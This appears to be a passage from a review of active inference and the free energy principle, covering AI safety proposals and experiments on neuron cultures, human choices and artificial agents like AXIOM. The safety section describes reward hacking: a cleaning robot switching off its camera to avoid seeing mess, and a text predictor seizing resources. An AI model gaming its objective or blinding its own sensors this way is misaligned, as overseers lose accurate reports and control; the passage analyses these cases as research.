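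Matching and maximising differ only when plans leave different amounts of uncertainty, because plans with equal entropy rank the same by risk as by expected reward. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* interprets matching more favourably, showing that an agent that maximises expected utility with limited information processing has the same objective as an active inference agent when the state is visible, and a slightly different one when it isn't. Moreno-Bote (2026), by contrast, argues in *Homeostasis Revisited and Reformulated Through Hidden Markov Model Control* that an agent trying to stay within safe bodily limits does better to maximise the probability of the desired observations directly than to use free energy as a bound on it.

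### What the formalism promises for AI safety

One commenter on Byrnes's post thinks matching could make AI safer. A common worry is that an AI rewarded for ending world hunger might do so by killing everyone. The commenter would instead record people's actions and the outcomes, train an agent to reproduce the distributions of both, then shift the preferred outcomes slightly while keeping the distribution of actions fixed. Byrnes doubts that anyone could collect the data. Many important human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible, and an AI that invents something new produces outcomes that no record contains.

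The risk penalty also ensures less caution than the proposal needs. If a designer gives a catastrophe a preferred probability of one in a billion, a plan with a 1 per cent chance of causing it has a risk of only 0.15 nats. That is about half the penalty in the table for always getting apples when the preference is 0.75. Setting the preferred probability to zero makes the penalty infinite for any plan that has any chance of causing the catastrophe. Almost every plan has some chance of causing it, so the agent could no longer rank those plans.

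*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* tests caution with a paraglider choosing which of two mountains to climb. One offers a 60 per cent chance of reaching a height of 1 km, and the other a 40 per cent chance of reaching 1.5 km. Failure means ending up in a chasm. With height as the reward, the active inference agent is indifferent, because the expected height and the entropy are the same for both mountains. An ordinary utility maximiser chooses the safer mountain if each extra metre matters less to it than the last. An active inference agent would do the same if its log preferences flattened out in the same way, so the caution here comes from the reward the designer chose.

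A preference distribution is no easier to inspect than a reward function. A designer can write down and read either one, and the formula for C(s) converts one into the other. If the agent learns its preferences, as Van de Cruys and colleagues expect people to, researchers have to work them out from its behaviour or its internals. Behaviour alone is ambiguous, because an agent that leaves the heating off may like the cold or believe the heater is broken.

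Kiefer makes the more radical argument in *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) that simulated agents have no motivation of their own, even when they run on free energy minimisation. Living things use the random fluctuations of their own matter to generate action, somewhat as a fire spreads by itself once lit. A digital computer suppresses such fluctuations so that its code runs exactly. According to Kiefer, this lack of real motivation predicts reward hacking, in which an AI scores well in ways its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera so that it never sees a mess. Kiefer also imagines a text predictor that seizes resources to make its inputs predictable, and jokingly equates this with active inference in a footnote.

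The equations can't settle whether hardware matters in this way, since variational free energy has the same value whether it is computed on a chip or by hand in a notebook. They do suggest another explanation for the robot's behavior, which is that switching off the camera lets it avoid readings it doesn't prefer, as staying in a dark room would. Suppose it prefers the reading "no mess" with probability 0.95 and the room is dirty. If the camera stays on, it reports a mess, which has a surprisal of about 3 nats under that preference. If the camera is off and a dead camera reports no mess, the surprisal is only 0.05 nats. Information about whether the room is clean can offset at most 0.69 nats of the difference, too little to change the decision.

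If the preferences concern the room itself, switching off the camera leaves the risk unchanged, because the robot still believes that the room is dirty. But a camera that is right 90 per cent of the time adds 0.325 nats of ambiguity, while a dead one adds none, so the robot would still have a slight reason to switch it off unless it needed the camera to plan its cleaning. In both versions, the robot's reason to switch off the camera depends on what the preferences are about and how the score treats uncertainty. Real motivation doesn't prevent this kind of avoidance either, since people sometimes leave bank statements unopened.

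## Experiments on neurons, people and artificial agents

Experiments can show whether active inference predicts behaviour better than its rivals, or whether an agent built on it works well, but they cannot refute the free energy principle as mathematics. Most experiments so far test one specific model, so their results are weaker evidence about the underlying theory than about that model.

### Neurons that played *Pong*

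Leventov cited the DishBrain experiment in defence of active inference. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, including Friston, reported it in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). Kagan works at Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company that developed the system. The team grew layers of roughly a million mouse or human neurons on chips covered with electrodes and connected them to a simplified *Pong*. Eight electrodes delivered pulses whose position and rate showed where the ball was. Activity in one region of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

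Kagan and colleagues used feedback suggested by active inference to try to teach neurons in a dish to play *Pong*. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same burst, at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation at 5 pulses per second, and the ball restarted in a random direction. If neurons act to keep their input predictable, they should learn to hit the ball.

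Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15. Rallies became longer in the cultures but not in the controls, which included chips without cells and a simulated paddle driven by noise. The reported test statistics imply an average improvement of about 0.6 standard deviations for mouse neurons and 0.9 for human ones. At first the human cultures played worse than the empty chips, but later both kinds of culture had longer rallies than every control group. However, the sessions came from only 9 mouse and 11 human cultures, and the tests treat each session as an independent observation, so the p-values (as low as 10⁻¹⁹) overstate the evidence.

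A second experiment varied what happened after a miss:

| Condition | After a miss | Longer rallies over the session |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Unpredictable stimulation, then a random restart | Yes |
| Silent | No stimulation for the same time, then a random restart | No, but longer than with no feedback by the end |
| No feedback | The ball bounces and play continues | No |

The cultures did not improve when they received information about the ball without feedback, and they did not improve as much with silence as with unpredictable stimulation. These results show that the feedback mattered, but not that its predictability did, because the signals for a hit and a miss also differed in rate and length. Kagan and colleagues mention that high firing rates can strengthen connections, so the burst after a hit might have reinforced whatever the neurons had just done. A cleaner test would match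 the two signals in everything except predictability.

Kagan and colleagues measured the entropy of the neurons' activity as a proxy for average surprise. It rose after unpredictable stimulation, as they had predicted, but rose even more after silence, which produced less learning. They call their results supportive but "not conclusive". The cultures also showed no robust improvement from day to day and seemed to start afresh in each session.

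The prediction defines surprise in the simplest way, as unpredictable input. If the cultures had sought out the noise, a theorist could have said that they expected it, as in the dark room debate. A negative result would have counted against the simple mechanism, but it could have been reconciled with active inference.

Much of the later criticism concerned wording. In Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, thirty scientists objected to the claims of intelligence and sentience made by Kagan and colleagues, who had used a definition of sentience that requires little more than being "responsive to sensory impressions". This dispute doesn't affect the evidence of learning, which bears on active inference as an account of neurons and not on the free energy principle.

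### Predicting how connections change

*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023) tested a more precise prediction. Isomura works at the Japanese research institute RIKEN. Friston, again a co-author, was at University College London and at VERSES, which sells software based on active inference.

In one experiment, 32 electrodes stimulated rat neurons. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, once a second. Half the electrodes followed the first source three quarters of the time and the second source otherwise, and the other half did the reverse. Separating the sources is like telling apart two voices at a party. Over the course of 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other.

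Isomura and colleagues then predicted this learning from its beginning:

1. They fitted a simple one-layer network to the neurons' responses in the first 10 sessions.
2. They worked out which cost function the activity of this network minimises. They had already proved that this cost equals variational free energy under a particular generative model. In that model, connection strengths encode beliefs about how the sources produce the stimuli, and firing thresholds encode prior beliefs about how often each source is on.
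3. They calculated how the connections would change if they descended this cost, and so predicted sessions 11 to 100 without using any more data.

Across 30 cultures, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4 per cent. This is a squared error, so a typical difference could be as large as a fifth of the strengths. The method also predicted more than 80 per cent of the neurons' responses in the final session.

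Isomura and colleagues also tested the theory with drugs. In simulations, the network learned to separate the sources when its prior probability for a source being on was the correct 0.5, but not when it was 0.2 or 0.8. The researchers gave some cultures a drug that made the neurons less excitable and others a drug that made them more excitable. Both drugs impaired learning, as the simulations predicted. If either drug had left learning intact, the claim that thresholds encode prior beliefs would have been harder to defend. But even without a theory of priors, one could expect over-excited or under-excited neurons to learn badly.

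The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (2025) calls this "the most direct evidence yet" for Bayesian inference in cultured networks. But the proof in step 2 covers any network whose activity and connections minimise a shared cost. The resulting learning rule strengthens connections between neurons that are active together and adds a term to keep activity stable. A researcher could propose that rule and make the same predictions without knowing about free energy. If the predictions had failed, Isomura and colleagues could have kept the principle and replaced the one-layer network.

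The connection strengths are also estimates that depend on the network model, not direct measurements. The experiment therefore supports one model of how these neurons learn, and is consistent with active inference's account of perception and learning. It does not test the account of action, because the cultures could not influence their stimuli.

### Two models of the same human choices

Leventov proposed settling the dispute about the cold lizard by testing whether reinforcement learning or active inference predicts its behaviour better. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), at the Freie Universität Berlin, made this comparison for people in *Active inference and the two-step task*. In this task, a person first chooses between two options. Each usually leads to its own second stage, but sometimes to the other option's. In the second stage, the person chooses again, between options whose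 chances of giving a reward drift slowly. An option the person hasn't tried for a while becomes uncertain, so trying it provides information as well as a possible reward.

Gijsen and colleagues reanalysed four public datasets. Active inference described two of them better than the standard reinforcement learning model did, and the two models performed about equally well on the others. In the two datasets that active inference described better, people planned more and showed signs of deliberate exploration. About half of all participants were sensitive to information gain in the way the theory describes, although the model did not fully capture how people explored.

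This is a direct test of active inference as a theory of choice, because a clear loss on all four datasets would have been evidence against it for this kind of task. But part of the improvement came from learning with whole probability distributions instead of single estimates of value, which a Bayesian agent that sought only reward could also do.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, including Friston, tested a different prediction in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (2015). An agent that minimises the risk term of expected free energy should try to keep its options open as well as get valuable outcomes. In simple choices between two options, people favoured more varied outcomes, and a model with this tendency explained their choices better than utility maximisation did. They did the same in a control task without explicit rewards. The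 result counts against pure reward-seeking, but any theory in which agents value variety for its own sake could explain it equally well.

### AXIOM against deep reinforcement learning

Researchers usually test artificial agents on their performance. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) introduced an active inference agent that learns to play simple video games from screen pixels. The lead researchers work for VERSES.

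AXIOM divides each frame into objects with a position, colour and shape, and sorts the objects into types. It models their movements with a shared set of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, and learns which situations lead to which motion and which reward. When no existing component fits a new observation well enough, AXIOM adds one. Every 500 frames it tries to merge similar components, to generalise from a few events. It simulates possible futures and chooses actions by their expected reward plus the information they would provide about the model's parameters.

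Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning systems. BBF learns without a model of the world, while DreamerV3 uses neural networks to learn one. Each system played ten games for 10,000 steps per game, with ten repetitions. The table gives the average total reward, and its last column shows the results for a version of AXIOM that ignored information gain.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
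|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM beat both BBF and DreamerV3 on six games and tied with one of them on two. Its average was lower than both of theirs on Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well in every game. AXIOM had 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But AXIOM also spent 252 to 534 milliseconds per step on planning, which made it slower overall than BBF, which does not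 plan. DreamerV3 also plans, and it was slower overall than AXIOM.

The last column matters most for the theory because information gain distinguishes expected free energy from simple reward-seeking. AXIOM scored higher without information gain on eight of the ten games, and its average over all ten rose from 71 to 85. Heins and colleagues explain that seeking information led the agent into situations where it lost points. Merging components was far more useful on some games. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt.

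AXIOM's advantage therefore seems to come from its assumptions about objects and how quickly it builds its model. Heins and colleagues also designed the games, which contain simple objects that move smoothly and seldom interact, as AXIOM assumes. They found that, with more practice, the competing systems improved on games where they had seemed to learn nothing. The comparison is good evidence for AXIOM when data are scarce and its assumptions hold, but it gives little support to active inference as a theory of choice and none to the free energy principle.

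### Learning a model from nothing

AXIOM's designers gave it the concept of an object. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), most of whom also work for VERSES, try to do without such prior knowledge. Their agent starts with no model and builds one, adding to it only when it meets something the model cannot explain. It keeps the transitions that belong to loops through rewarded states, so that it can return to those states, and excludes transitions that lead to punished ones. To act, it works backwards from the nearest goal to find the shortest route.

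They illustrate the method with a small arcade game that has a ball and a paddle. They also argue that reward-based methods are suboptimal by construction because they assign values to states of the world and not to beliefs. This claim is too strong, since an optimal reward-based planner that cannot fully observe its world already assigns values to its beliefs.

A related paper from the same year, *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, gives an agent several candidate models and has it choose the actions that would best distinguish between them, much as a scientist chooses an experiment. The paper demonstrates this on a small artificial puzzle with three balls. Both papers offer new designs for agents, and a working simulation shows that a design is feasible, not that brains use it.

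### One food source or two

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared active inference with two other theories of agents that need no external reward, the maximum occupancy principle and empowerment. Moreno-Bote helped to develop the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible. Such an agent avoids starving because death would leave it with only one possible action. Under empowerment, an agent favours situations in which its actions have the most influence on what it will observe.

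Each agent lived on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. Every step used one unit of energy, and finding food restored 15, up to a maximum of 30. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and the agent could see whether a source was full only by standing on it. The active inference agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy.

The active inference agent settled at one food source when it always chose the best-scoring action. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but it looked only five steps ahead and the sources were eight steps apart. Only the occupancy agent kept moving between the two.

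The active inference agent's behaviour depended on how strictly it followed its scores. At the strictest setting tested, it spent 99.8 per cent of its time on one source and survived for an average of 4,883 steps. At the loosest, it roamed over most of the grid but survived for only 539 steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also chose an intermediate setting at which it survived about as long as the occupancy agent. At that setting, it made 3.8 trips between the sources per thousand steps, while the occupancy agent made 13.3.

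Under this version of the score, the agent's best choice is to stay put. Standing on a food source reduces ambiguity by 0.69 nats at every step, even if the agent has just checked it. The agent gains nothing by varying its route, because it has no preference between locations and knows exactly where each move will take it.

Adding an explicit drive for information would probably not change this. In the version where visits do not deplete the food, a source the agent saw one step ago has an 80 per cent chance of being unchanged, so looking again provides 0.50 nats of information. The other source provides up to 0.69 nats, but only after an eight-step walk. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore more widely where uncertainty is spread across the environment.

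The researchers also had to choose a penalty for dying. The agent's stated preferences implied a value of about 1,382, but they used 100 because the larger value made the agent so cautious that its behaviour hardly varied. Using 1,382 would therefore have made the contrast greater. The experiment shows how one set of preferences affects behaviour in one small world. To decide between the theories, researchers would have to show which agent real animals resemble.

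### Robots and general agents

Some robotics researchers use ideas close to active inference without adopting all of it. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026) describes AICON, which comes from a robotics group at the Technische Universität Berlin. In AICON, a designer writes down regularities that link quantities in the world, for example that a cube can go into a drawer only if the drawer is open. The robot uses each regularity both to update its beliefs and to work out which action would bring it closer to its goal.

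Like active inference, AICON closely links perceiving and acting, but it follows the steepest path towards the goal given its current beliefs instead of comparing possible futures by their expected free energy. If the drawer turns out to be closed, opening it becomes the next subgoal, even though nobody programmed that order. Mengers and colleagues report that real robots have used the method to open drawers, stack blocks and recover from failures. They trace AICON to their earlier work on robots that learn about objects by handling them, so its success supports linking perceiving and acting closely, but not active inference as a whole.

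De Vries argues for using the full framework in robots. One argument is that an agent whose computations consist of many small local updates can be interrupted at any time and still act on its best current estimate, which is useful when time or battery power runs short. The argument is theoretical, and De Vries presents no benchmark comparisons with existing methods.

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading general agents of late 2026 differently. They train large neural networks by gradient descent to predict text, train them further with human feedback and reinforcement learning, and connect them to software tools. De Vries acknowledges that systems based on language models already rival or exceed human experts at processing documents and writing code. Training to predict text lowers average surprisal, which variational free energy bounds, but it uses no prior preferences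 or score for plans. The success of these agents therefore shows that general competence does not require expected free energy.
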